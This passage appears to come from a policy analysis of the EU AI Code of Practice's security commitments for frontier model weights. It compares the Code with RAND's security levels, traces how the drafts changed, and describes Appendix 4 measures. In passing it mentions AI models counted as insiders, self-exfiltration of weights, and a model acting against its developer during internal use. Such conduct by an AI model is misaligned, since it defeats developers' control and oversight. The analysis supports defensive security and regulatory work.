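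The company can hire a team to imitate the attack, a practice called red-teaming. Suppose one in five attacks of the kind the Code describes would succeed. A single exercise would then miss the weakness 80% of the time, and three independent exercises would all miss it about half the time. The company would need 14 exercises to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, at up to EUR 1 million each if they matched the attackers' full budget. Measure 6.1 does not specify how reliably the defences must work, so a company and a reviewer could agree on the one-in-five figure and still disagree about whether the goal is met.

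They could also disagree about which attackers are on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares company practice with the Code, credits Anthropic with clearly defining which attackers its security standard covers. In its policy, Anthropic promised protection against "corporate espionage teams", among others. Habryka pointed out that Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and argued that an executive at one of those companies could give such a team physical access to the machines.

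Anthropic staff replied that this threat was out of scope. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, and one employee read "insiders" as including people at partner companies who have authorised access. Habryka estimated that a broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, but the policy's definition covered access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader. Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year.

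Companies gain less under the Code by moving people between categories of attacker, because their protections must stop both outsiders and insiders, and the glossary makes no exception for sophisticated insiders. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic said that good policies need flexibility and gave its revised list of attackers as an example. Measure 6.1 allows that flexibility only if the protections still meet the Code's minimum.

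### A worked Security Goal

A fictional developer has one model on the market and a stronger one in training. It rates how much each can help with cyberattacks using the tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code. A tier 1 model helps with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model gives small organisations substantial new capability, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help. The model on the market is in tier 1, and the developer expects the one in training to reach tier 2 in eight months.

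A weak Security Goal might read:

> We protect our models against non-state external attackers, malicious insiders and other attackers we expect, in line with industry best practice. We review this goal as our models develop.

Most of this comes directly from Measure 6.1. METR's template has a similar sentence, followed by an instruction to describe the goal at each risk tier, but this developer has ignored that instruction. The draft commits the company to stopping the attackers defined in the glossary. A reviewer would ask which other attackers the company expects and, if the answer is none, what evidence it considered. They would also ask what changes at tier 2, since the same text would suit a model with no hacking ability. The reference to best practice doesn't answer either question, because it concerns what other companies do, not which attackers their defences can stop.

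The security chapter of OpenAI's public summary lists controls against insider threats but does not specify which outside attackers the company means to stop. A company may have a more specific goal than it publishes, because the Code lets signatories remove details from public versions if disclosing them would weaken security.

An adequate goal for the fictional developer could look like this:

| Attackers to stop | From when | Reason |
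|---|---|---|
| Outside groups of ten professionals with six months, EUR 1 million and their own attack infrastructure | Now | Required minimum |
| Insiders, including staff at cloud hosts and the company's own AI models, and accidental leaks | Now | Required minimum |
| Criminal groups and corporate spies with up to EUR 10 million | Now | The value of the weights would justify the expense |
| State services that use common techniques against many companies at once | Now | The company is exposed to these attacks whatever its model can do |
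| State services that target the company specifically | Before the new model reaches tier 2 | The company expects them to want a model that automates attacks |

The goal would also cover every checkpoint and every copy of the weights, and the company would commit to pausing training before the model reaches tier 2 if its defences against targeted state attacks are not ready. Because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, the company would treat the model as tier 2 as soon as it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that tier. OpenAI says it has done this with its own thresholds.

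METR's template also calls for protection against most malicious attackers before a company develops a model that reaches the template's cyberattack tier. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to choose specific protections when a model reaches a given capability level, based on the threats at that time. Measure 6.2 lets signatories phase in their protections, but if a signatory waited until a model reached that level to set its Security Goal, the goal would not take expected capabilities into account.

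A reviewer could check each line of the adequate version. The EUR 10 million figure depends on what the weights are worth and how often an attack would succeed, so the reviewer would ask for both estimates. They would also ask which employees of the cloud hosts count as insiders and what success rate the company means by "stop".

They would also ask about recent incidents. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services agency, cites reports that three individuals gained unauthorised access to that model, and adds that Anthropic says it has revoked the access. The incident gives the developer a reason to expect small groups to target a model with strong hacking abilities. It is weaker evidence about who would try to steal the weights, because the three reportedly gained access to the model without copying it.

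The last row of the table raises the hardest questions, because the developer has eight months to prepare for a state that targets it specifically, and new data-centre defences can take years to build. A reviewer would ask for the construction schedule and the name of the person who can halt training if the work runs late.

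## How does the Code's minimum compare with RAND's security levels?

The Code's definition of an outside attacker closely follows one in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system is at SL3 if it "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers.

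### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Another six were information security specialists in national security agencies. The others came from the security industry, had previously worked at AI companies, or specialised in insider threats. RAND also searched academic papers, government documents and press reports for real attacks.

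The team compiled 38 "attack vectors" from this material, which are ways of getting closer to a model's weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts knew of unpublicized cases, or if most experts who commented thought it new but likely.

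The experts then helped score how feasible each vector is for each grade of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80%). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained.

These scores determine much of what each security level contains. RAND generally places a defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Getting a trained agent hired by the company scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against that start at SL4. In RAND's table, nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC3 (the figure in the report's text is eight), so SL3 has to cover the other 29.

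An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If it has a 15% chance of success and five groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56%. A company that many groups want to rob may therefore need some defences that RAND reserves for a higher level.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed more about weak attackers than strong ones. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but for SL3 some wanted slightly stricter measures and others slightly looser ones. They disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

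### Where the Code's attacker fits

RAND defines each grade by the resources behind a single operation. The last row of the table shows the Code's minimum for comparison.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
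| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but fewer resources) | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |
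| The Code's non-state external threats | About ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to EUR 1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | None named |

The Code's attacker matches RAND's OC3 on people, time, infrastructure and access. The Code gives the attacker a budget of EUR 1 million, worth about $1.17 million when the Code appeared, while OC3 gives $1 million. This difference is minor because the budget at RAND's next level is $10 million.

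The main difference is that the Code's minimum covers only "non-state" attackers. RAND grades an operation by its resources, whoever runs it, and the grades' titles are only examples. If a state agency put ten people and $1 million into an attack, RAND would count it as OC3, but the Code's minimum would not cover it. In practice, defences that stop a non-state group with the same resources should also stop the agency, unless it uses powers that criminals lack, such as intercepting a country's communications. The operation would then be closer to OC4.

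RAND includes insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. It assumes that insiders have far fewer resources than the ten professionals but significant access, such as a senior researcher's. The Code sets no limit on insiders' resources and also counts AI models as insiders, so its minimum for insider threats is at least as broad as RAND's.

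Some attackers fall between two grades. The criminal group with EUR 10 million in the example Security Goal has an OC4 budget but no state backing. RAND describes the grades as thresholds along a continuum and advises companies to choose the closest one and adjust. To defend against this group, a company could start from SL3 and add the SL4 measures that address what the extra money can buy, such as more unknown software flaws.

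RAND has not changed its definitions of attackers since 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints them with the same team sizes and budgets, although the ten professionals in an OC3 team now have much better AI tools. In 2024, RAND's experts estimated that OC3 attackers had a 20–40% chance of having large-scale access to unknown software flaws, and OC4 attackers a 60–80% chance. RAND calls for four independent layers of defence at SL4 because attackers at that level have so many of these flaws. If AI tools give OC3 attackers a similar supply, the same reasoning applies to them, and the SL3 measures of 2024 may no longer stop them.

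### Appendix 4 and the SL3 measures

The Code's minimum Security Goal is close to the outcome RAND defines as SL3, a system that can probably stop OC3 attackers. RAND also sets a benchmark for SL3, a list of measures that includes everything in SL1 and SL2. The list in the Code's Appendix 4 is shorter and looser than that benchmark.

| Kind of measure | Appendix 4 of the Code | RAND's benchmark, with the level where it appears |
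|---|---|---|
| Control of accounts and networks | Multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, separate guest network, checks on devices that join the network | Same kinds of measure, all in place by SL3 |
| Software updates | "Regular" | SL3: critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems |
| Copies of the weights | Register of all devices and locations | SL3: a small number of centrally managed locations |
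| Encryption of stored weights | At least 256-bit, "as appropriate" | SL2: at least 256-bit |
| Staff access to the weights | Hardened interfaces, few people with other access | SL3: copy-resistant interfaces for everyone, with suggested limits on numbers |
| Outside security reviews | If internal expertise is inadequate, "as appropriate" | SL2: mandatory |
| Red-teaming | Frequent, "as appropriate" | SL3: a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code |
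| Security of suppliers | Not listed | SL3: as strong as the company's own |
| Approval of sensitive code changes by two people | Not listed | SL3 |
| Independent layers of defence | Not listed | SL3: two |
| Confidential computing (protecting weights inside the chip while it uses them) | "As appropriate" | SL4: when available |
| Tests of staff integrity | Periodic | SL4: occasional |

Most of Appendix 4 has a counterpart in RAND's first three levels. The general security section is especially close and shares some technical details, such as the 802.1X standard for checking devices. The Code also requires detection software on all networks and devices, and a security team to respond to its alerts. RAND introduces basic versions of these at SL1 and strengthens them at higher levels.

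The Code rarely specifies how much of a measure is enough. For example, Appendix 4 suggests limiting how fast data can leave an interface that has access to the weights, but gives no figure. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year where researchers can run their own code on the weights. Similarly, the Code sets no minimum size for a security team, while RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.

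Leaving out numbers makes Appendix 4 easier to apply to companies of different sizes and slower to go out of date. RAND's numbers are also only suggestions, and its experts disagreed about some of them. Some thought a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical. Without numbers, however, two signatories can both claim "limited" access when 20 people can access the weights at one and 500 can at the other.

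The Code requires less outside review than SL2. RAND recommends that an accredited outside organisation review and test a system before the company considers it secure. Appendix 4 of the Code requires an outside review only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company judges this itself. One reason for outside review is that a weak security team may not recognise its own weakness.

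"As appropriate" weakens other measures less, because the signatory must still achieve the objective behind each listed mitigation. For instance, a signatory may decide that confidential computing is not appropriate for its chips, but it must then find another way to prevent unauthorised access to the weights while the model is running.

The omission of suppliers is more serious. RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of making progress through the services and equipment a company uses, and the same chance through outside code it builds into its software. Both routes are well within the abilities of the Code's ten professionals, yet none of the security measures in Appendix 4 deals with suppliers directly. RAND warns that extra strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a signatory has to address suppliers to meet its Security Goal, even if it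 has better encryption or guards.

Appendix 4 also has no equivalent of RAND's independent layers. At SL3, a company has to assume that attackers may exploit an unknown software flaw or have unexpected access, so it needs two layers that would each protect the weights if the other failed completely. Testers should try to break each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system counts as having failed. A company can adopt every measure in Appendix 4 and still depend on a single login system, so an attacker who takes over that system could get through most of the other defences.

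The Code goes further than SL3 in some areas. It includes confidential computing and staff integrity tests, which RAND places at SL4. RAND added confidential computing, although it was not yet ready for production use, because nearly all its experts considered it important. The Code also covers two problems missing from RAND's list of attack vectors: models that copy their own weights, and tampering with training data. RAND left out tampering because it is less likely to be part of a theft.

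Even with these additions, the Code's list falls short of SL4. Appendix 4 does not require keeping the weights on physically separate systems, limiting outgoing data through hardware, or maintaining four independent layers of defence, all of which RAND calls for at that level. It also does not require the eight layers of defence that RAND calls for at SL5, or storing the weights either on a completely isolated network or inside special tamper-proof hardware, as SL5 does.

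A signatory that adopts only the measures in Appendix 4 would fall short of RAND's SL3 benchmark. Missing that benchmark does not in itself breach the Code, and RAND accepts that a company can reach the same result by other means. But if RAND's experts are right about what ten professionals can do, the listed measures alone are unlikely to meet the Security Goal.

### What Measure 7.3 requires

The final Code does not require any RAND level, although earlier drafts gave the levels a larger role. RAND's report has a formal role only in Measure 7.3, which covers the contents of the Model Report. Signatories must describe how their protections meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance", and the Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

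This duty only requires a signatory to describe how far its security aligns with a standard. The word "or" and the use of RAND as an example suggest that a signatory could write about a different standard and leave RAND out. The AI Office could reasonably ask why, since RAND's is the only report the Code names in this passage. A signatory that reports reaching only SL2 has still met the duty, but it would have a problem under Measure 6.2, because SL2 is not designed to stop the ten professionals in the minimum Security Goal.

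Measure 7.3 of the Code requires a signatory that replaces a mitigation listed in Appendix 4 to justify how the alternative achieves the same objective. The signatory does not have to justify leaving out a measure that appears only in RAND's benchmark.

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. The AI Office can still use RAND's report as evidence of what experts considered necessary in 2024. But to find a company in breach, it would have to show that the company's protection was inadequate under Article 55, and failing to adopt a RAND measure does not prove that by itself.

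A claim such as "our security is aligned with SL3" is of little use to the AI Office, because the company could mean either the outcome or the benchmark. A more useful description would name the attackers the company has tested itself against, state which SL3 measures it has adopted, and explain what it does instead of the others. It would also cover each place that holds the weights, since RAND's benchmarks are meant to protect models in training, in research, in internal use, in public services and on customers' premises. A company could be at SL3 in its training cluster but at SL2 in a data centre that serves customers, and a thief would then target the data centre.

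### Other standards

Signatories can also cite other standards in their Model Reports, but few directly address the theft of weights. The best-known is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it assesses its own risks, chooses controls to address them and regularly reviews the results. An accredited auditor can certify that the company does so.

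ISO/IEC 27001 applies to organisations of every kind, so it contains nothing specific to model weights and does not specify which attackers to stop. A company chooses which parts of its organisation the certificate covers, so a certificate for its customer platform may not include the cluster where it trains its models. Certification is good evidence that a company manages security systematically, but it does not show that the company could withstand an attack by ten professionals over several months.

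NIST, the US standards agency, publishes more detailed guidance, and RAND includes some of it in its security levels. SL2 includes NIST's framework for secure software development. SL3 includes SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, a demanding set of US government requirements for cloud services. A company that complies with SP 800-171 has therefore completed one part of SL3, but it still needs the measures RAND designed specifically for weights, such as copy-resistant interfaces.

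*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary security standards for developers of the most advanced models. Two of its proposed levels use the attackers from RAND's SL4 and SL5, but it focuses mainly on integrity, which means preventing anyone from secretly altering a model. Copying the weights doesn't alter the model, so a company could do well on such a standard and still have its weights stolen.

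The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI later based a standard, EN 304 223, on it. Both cover AI systems from design to disposal and ask developers for proportionate protection where their weights could be confidential. They are meant for AI systems in general, including those of small companies, and don't specify an attacker that the protection must stop. A signatory to the EU Code could use them to check that it hasn't overlooked a basic step, but not to show that it has met its Security Goal.

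The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also preparing harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their joint AI committee, CEN/CLC/JTC 21, submitted the draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and how to test defences against them.

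The draft supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems, and not the security duty in Article 55. A provider of a systemic-risk model therefore could not rely on it for a presumption that its weights are secure enough. The draft also leaves conventional server and network security to other standards, so a company could follow it in full and still keep its weights on a poorly protected server.

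Two newer documents build directly on RAND's work. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. The task force is a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from leading AI companies. The draft adds to NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and covers only requirements that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant to enable companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US national programme with the same goal.

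The SL5 draft is much more specific about weights than the general standards. It requires the systems that use the weights to be in isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building, inside a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if the other defences fail. An inspector could check these requirements directly. But Thiergart and colleagues leave many conventional controls for later versions, so meeting every requirement in this draft would not yet amount to SL5.

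In a 2026 follow-up for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the security levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. They identify 44 ways to steal these insights, including six that were not in the 2024 report, such as drawing secrets out of staff in conversation. They start with protection of the weights and add measures mainly to limit how many people know a whole technique.

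The Code's measures for unreleased models protect weights and the systems that hold them, but do not mention this know-how. Its general security measures help protect documents and code on the company's network, but much of the know-how is in researchers' heads. According to the RAND follow-up, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals two years of that progress could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computation, without access to the weights.

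## How did the security commitments change between the drafts and the final text?

Independent experts drafted the Code between October 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office appointed them to chair four working groups, and about 1,000 stakeholders from industry, research, civil society and governments took part. The group on technical risk mitigation, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, handled security against theft.

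The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), they received 354 written submissions on it before releasing the second draft on 19 December. They received another 336 submissions before publishing the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) on 11 March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July.

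| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security objective | Protection in proportion to risk; no attacker named | Stop well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | Stop well-resourced "non-state-level" adversaries and insiders, including AI | Meet a Security Goal that covers non-state external threats, insiders and other expected attackers |
| RAND level as the floor | None | SL3 benchmark | SL3 goal "or equivalent" | None |
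| State attackers | Not mentioned | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects them | At least SL4 required if the company reasonably foresees them | Part of the Security Goal if "expected" |
| Listed measures | Four broad kinds, optional | 26, required | 25, as examples | 25, required but replaceable |
| Performance indicators | None yet for security | Two, each with a 100% target | None | None |
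| Outside security reviews | Accredited reviews, optional | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, "as necessary", as an example | Regular, "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| What the company protects | Weights and what is needed to train or use the model | Weights and associated assets | Weights and associated assets | Weights and physical infrastructure |
| Open-weight models | Exempt once released | Protected until open release | Protected until the decision to release | Protected until the public can download them; models inferior to an open-weight model also exempt |
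| Retired closed models | Protected after deployment, no end point | Protected until secure deletion | Protected until secure deletion | Protected until secure deletion |

### The named level

In the first draft, the chairs asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier of risk, and how these should differ from standards in other fields. Five weeks later, they chose RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop about ten professionals with $1 million. In their note on the second draft, they said that readers had wanted more concrete measures and that they believed SL3 was appropriate. They did not explain why they preferred it to SL2 or SL4, and they expected more feedback on the choice.

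The second draft tied signatories to the SL3 "benchmark", RAND's list of measures. In the third draft, the chairs changed this to the SL3 "security goal", the outcome those measures are meant to achieve. To meet the benchmark, a company would have needed two independent layers of defence and two people to approve sensitive code changes, although the chairs had put neither measure in their own list. After the change, it could instead look for another way to stop the same attackers. The chairs said they made the change in response to feedback that the security measures were too prescriptive.

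The final text replaces the named security level with a glossary definition of non-state external threats, which closely match the outside attackers in SL3. The chairs attached notes on their changes to the second and third drafts, but not to the final text. They give no reason for dropping SL3 in their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

The chairs may have preferred a definition in the Code itself because it stays the same if RAND revises its scale, and because RAND did not write its benchmarks as a compliance regime. They had also promised to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics", and a level from an outside report could count as one. These are inferences, and the chairs may have had other motives.

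When the chairs dropped SL3, they also dropped RAND's rough standard of reliability, which was that a system "can likely thwart" the attackers. They did not replace that standard with another.

### From required measures to examples and back

The list of measures stayed almost the same length after the second draft, but how binding it was changed twice. The second draft required signatories to encrypt their weights with at least 256-bit security. In the third draft, encryption was one of several "illustrative examples" joined by "or", so signatories could leave it out if they reached SL3 by other means. The final text again requires encryption "as appropriate", unless the signatory justifies a substitute.

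In an inspection under the third draft, the AI Office would have had to show that a company without encryption fell short of SL3. The final text lets it start by asking the company to show its encryption or justify not having it.

The chairs did not explain why they made the list binding again. The final arrangement resembles one of their drafting principles from March, that the Code should recognise a less burdensome approach if a company can show it is as safe or safer. The final text also gives a practical reason for departing from a listed measure: companies differ in their organisation and digital infrastructure.

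The second draft limited the number of people with direct access to the weights. The third draft, in March, dropped this limit, and the final text restored it in July. The final text also added tests of staff integrity and checks for tampering with training data. It removed a measure that was in both earlier lists, storing weights on dedicated devices that hold only equally sensitive material. The third draft was the first to treat AI models as possible insiders, because the chairs wanted to cover a model that acts against its developer during internal use.

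The final text also cut most references to technical standards. The second and third drafts required measures, including those for security testing, to conform to standards such as NIST's SP 800-53. Signatories now only have to report how far their protections align with such standards. The final text is therefore looser than the third draft, which made the examples optional but still required conformity with up-to-date standards.

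### What stakeholders asked for

Two submissions in the German parliament's lobby register show what one company, very probably Microsoft, wanted. The submissions do not name their author, but an entry in the Lobbyregister (2025) lists both under one project and is timestamped 24 September 2025 at 14:59:27. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows a version of the entry for Microsoft Deutschland, the company's German subsidiary, that ended at the same second.

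In the earlier submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, the company objected to "overly prescriptive" security measures, including those for stored weights. It asked for measures that were based on risk and outcomes and that distinguished between more and less sensitive assets, and it suggested leaving the details to technical standards where feasible. It did not ask the chairs to lower the SL3 minimum.

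The third draft came close to meeting this request, since it kept SL3 and turned the measures into examples. The chairs had received hundreds of other submissions, so this one may not have persuaded them.

The company's response to that draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asks for many cuts but none to the weight-security measures. It mentions the security commitment only as one of several that the chairs could merge to shorten the text. The company would probably have objected if it considered SL3 unreachable, so the lack of an objection is some evidence that at least one large developer could accept the minimum that the chairs later removed.

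Two of its other requests would still have affected security. It wanted to make reporting voluntary for "near misses", which could include thefts that staff stop in time. It also wanted the chairs to remove an early assessment of each model, from which the AI Office would have learned about weak security before the model went on sale.

Other groups had different priorities. In an open letter reported in Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve industry associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient, and complained about its reporting obligations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) argued instead that the draft had moved away from transparency and fundamental rights. CAIDP belonged to three of the four working groups, but not the one that wrote the security measures.

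The chairs' notes rarely identify who asked for a change. They mention providers when discussing paperwork, but on security they refer only to "feedback", so it is unclear what open-source developers and security researchers asked for or whether they influenced the result.

### The indicators

The chairs originally planned to attach key performance indicators to the Code's measures so that companies and the AI Office could use numbers to check compliance. The second draft contained preliminary examples, two of which concerned security: the percentage of access points to unreleased weights that had the specified controls, and the percentage of copies and versions of the weights that had the required protections. Both had a target of 100%. The second indicator also appeared under the measure on public disclosure, where it did not belong, which suggests that the chairs were working quickly.

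If a company had protected 38 of the 40 copies of its unreleased weights, including checkpoints, backups and copies in customers' data centres, it would have reported 95% and missed the target. But the indicator could only include copies the company knew about, so if it had protected all 40 and forgotten two other old backups, it would have reported 100%.

In the third draft, the chairs removed all indicators and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final text. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, but did not explain why they preferred reports to numbers. The submission that is probably Microsoft's had objected that indicators based on engineering hours, such as a 75% target for one comparison of effort on safety tests with effort on other projects, would lock in current methods and discourage automation. That objection applies less to the security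 indicators, which counted protected copies and access points regardless of the work involved in protecting them.

The security reporting requirements became more specific mainly in the final text. The third draft required a general description of all risk mitigations and their limitations. Measure 7.3 of the final text requires signatories to describe their Security Goal, all their security measures and how those measures meet the goal. But the chairs kept the duty to explain limitations only for safety mitigations, such as filters and refusal training. A signatory can therefore comply without disclosing known weaknesses in its security, even though the AI Office would find them more useful than another description of its strengths.

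### Outside review and early warning

The requirement for outside security reviews weakened after December. The second draft required frequent reviews by an accredited third party. The March draft dropped the word "accredited" and made these reviews an example of what a company might do "as necessary to mitigate systemic risks". The final text made outside review a listed measure again, but only for companies whose own expertise is inadequate.

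The chairs gave no specific reason for that condition in the rule on security reviews. The company behind the lobby-register submissions had proposed a similar condition for a different duty, the testing of models by outside experts. It wanted the Code to encourage such testing only if, among other conditions, the developer lacked sufficient expertise of its own. The chairs did not accept that proposal and kept a duty to use outside evaluators for many models.

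A less noticed change concerns what signatories report to the AI Office while a model is still in training. Under the third draft, a signatory had to send the AI Office an assessment within four weeks of notifying it that a model met, or would meet, the computation threshold. The assessment had to cover the model's expected capabilities, the planned security measures and any serious risks during development. The draft listed security too weak for the expected capabilities as one example of such a risk. If the risk was significant and the situation changed, the signatory had to send updates at later milestones.

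The submission, probably from Microsoft, argued that assessing a model before training ends would be premature and misleading, because the most informative tests come later. This is a reasonable objection to early claims about what a model can do, but it is weaker for security, because a thief can copy the weights before those tests take place. The chairs noted that some mitigations, particularly security measures, can take up to a year to put in place.

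The final text has no such assessment of each model. After providers and others complained about paperwork, the chairs had announced that they expected to streamline these duties further. The AI Office therefore learns the details of a particular model's security only from the Model Report, around the time the model goes on sale.

### What the Code stopped covering

All three drafts covered more than model weights. The third draft's "associated assets" included training data, training code and algorithmic insights. The final security commitment does not mention these assets. The term "associated assets" still appears in the glossary's definition of self-exfiltration, apparently left over from the earlier text.

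The chairs gave no reason for the cut. Under the third draft, a company that protected its weights well but left its training code exposed would have breached the commitment. The final text leaves the protection of that code to the company's general network security.

The final text requires companies to protect a model's weights until the public can download them, which closed a gap in the third draft. Under that draft, protection lasted only until "a decision to release" the weights, so a company that decided in March to publish a model in June could have stopped protecting it in March, even if it later changed its mind. All versions required companies to keep protecting closed models after withdrawing them from sale, and in the versions from December onwards this duty lasted until the weights were securely deleted.

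The exemption for models inferior to an open-weight model appeared only in the final text. The first draft excluded models whose own weights were public, but no draft exempted a company from protecting a closed model, even if someone else had published a better one. The third draft reduced some duties for models similar to an earlier, safe model, but not the security duties.

The chairs did not explain this exemption in their closing statement either. They did express concern there that the computation threshold would soon cover far more models than they had planned for. An exemption for models behind the open-weight frontier would relieve many of the companies they had never meant to include, but the chairs did not make that connection, and they called on the Commission to solve the problem by other means.

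### Is the final text weaker than the third draft?

On balance, the final text is weaker than the third draft, mainly because it covers less. However, it is slightly stricter for a company with a leading model and no attackers to fear beyond criminals and insiders. That company has to stop much the same attackers as under SL3, and it must also adopt the listed measures or justify its substitutes. The third draft, from March, was more flexible because it gave the company more freedom to choose its own methods.

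A company that sells only mid-ranked models gains the most from the changes. It would have had to meet SL3 under the third draft, but the final text can exempt it from the whole security commitment. A company with both leading and mid-ranked models gains less, because it probably keeps them on the same systems and would have to build a separate, less secure environment to save money on the weaker ones.

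The comparison is closest for state attackers. The second draft only encouraged companies to reach SL4 if they expected such attackers. The third draft made SL4 the minimum for any company that could "reasonably foresee" threats at RAND's OC4, the category for standard operations by leading state groups. In principle, the final text goes further, because a company has to stop every attacker it expects, including any beyond OC4. But it returns to the narrower word "expected" and drops the fixed level that the AI Office could have used to judge a company's security.

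A signatory could use this history to argue that it may ignore an attack that is foreseeable but not likely. The argument is not conclusive, because the chairs rewrote the whole commitment and never indicated that they meant to narrow this duty. But it makes a broad reading harder to defend than it would have been under the March wording. So the final text is probably weaker in practice against state attackers too, because a company can more easily leave them out of its Security Goal.

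The public will also learn less about companies' security. The third draft required published reports to describe security measures in as much detail as possible without helping attackers or revealing sensitive business information. The final text requires only a summary with high-level descriptions, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports opposite complaints about the final Code. A group of members of the European Parliament objected to late cuts to public transparency and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They also complained that Parliament had not been consulted on the significant late changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents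 technology companies, still considered the Code too prescriptive. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had opened what it called the last drafting round, with written comments due by 30 March. The draft that stakeholders commented on in that round still had the SL3 floor and lacked the exemption for inferior models.

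## What technical protections does the Code list for unreleased weights?

Appendix 4 of the Code has 25 entries in five parts. Each entry sets a mitigation objective that signatories must achieve and lists a mitigation for it. For example, one objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters", and the listed mitigation is a secure register of every device and location that holds them.

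Appendix 4.1 covers the company's general network, 4.2 covers the weights themselves, and 4.3 covers the software through which people and programs use them. The other two parts cover insiders and testing. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 apply to "unreleased" weights, meaning weights that the public cannot download. Commitment 6 supports this reading because it lasts until the weights are public or deleted. If a signatory read the word as "not yet launched", the models it sells would go without the measures designed for weights.

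### Objectives and substitutes

Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a listed mitigation with another measure that achieves the same objective, for example because its infrastructure is unusual. It must still meet every objective, so excellent guards at a data centre do not make up for unencrypted backups.

Appendix 4.2 calls for encryption keys to be stored on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a single computer. A company with thousands of servers might prefer hardware security modules, which are separate tamper-resistant devices that hold keys for many computers. This substitution might be sound because the objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit, and with either device, a thief who copies the encrypted files does not get the key.

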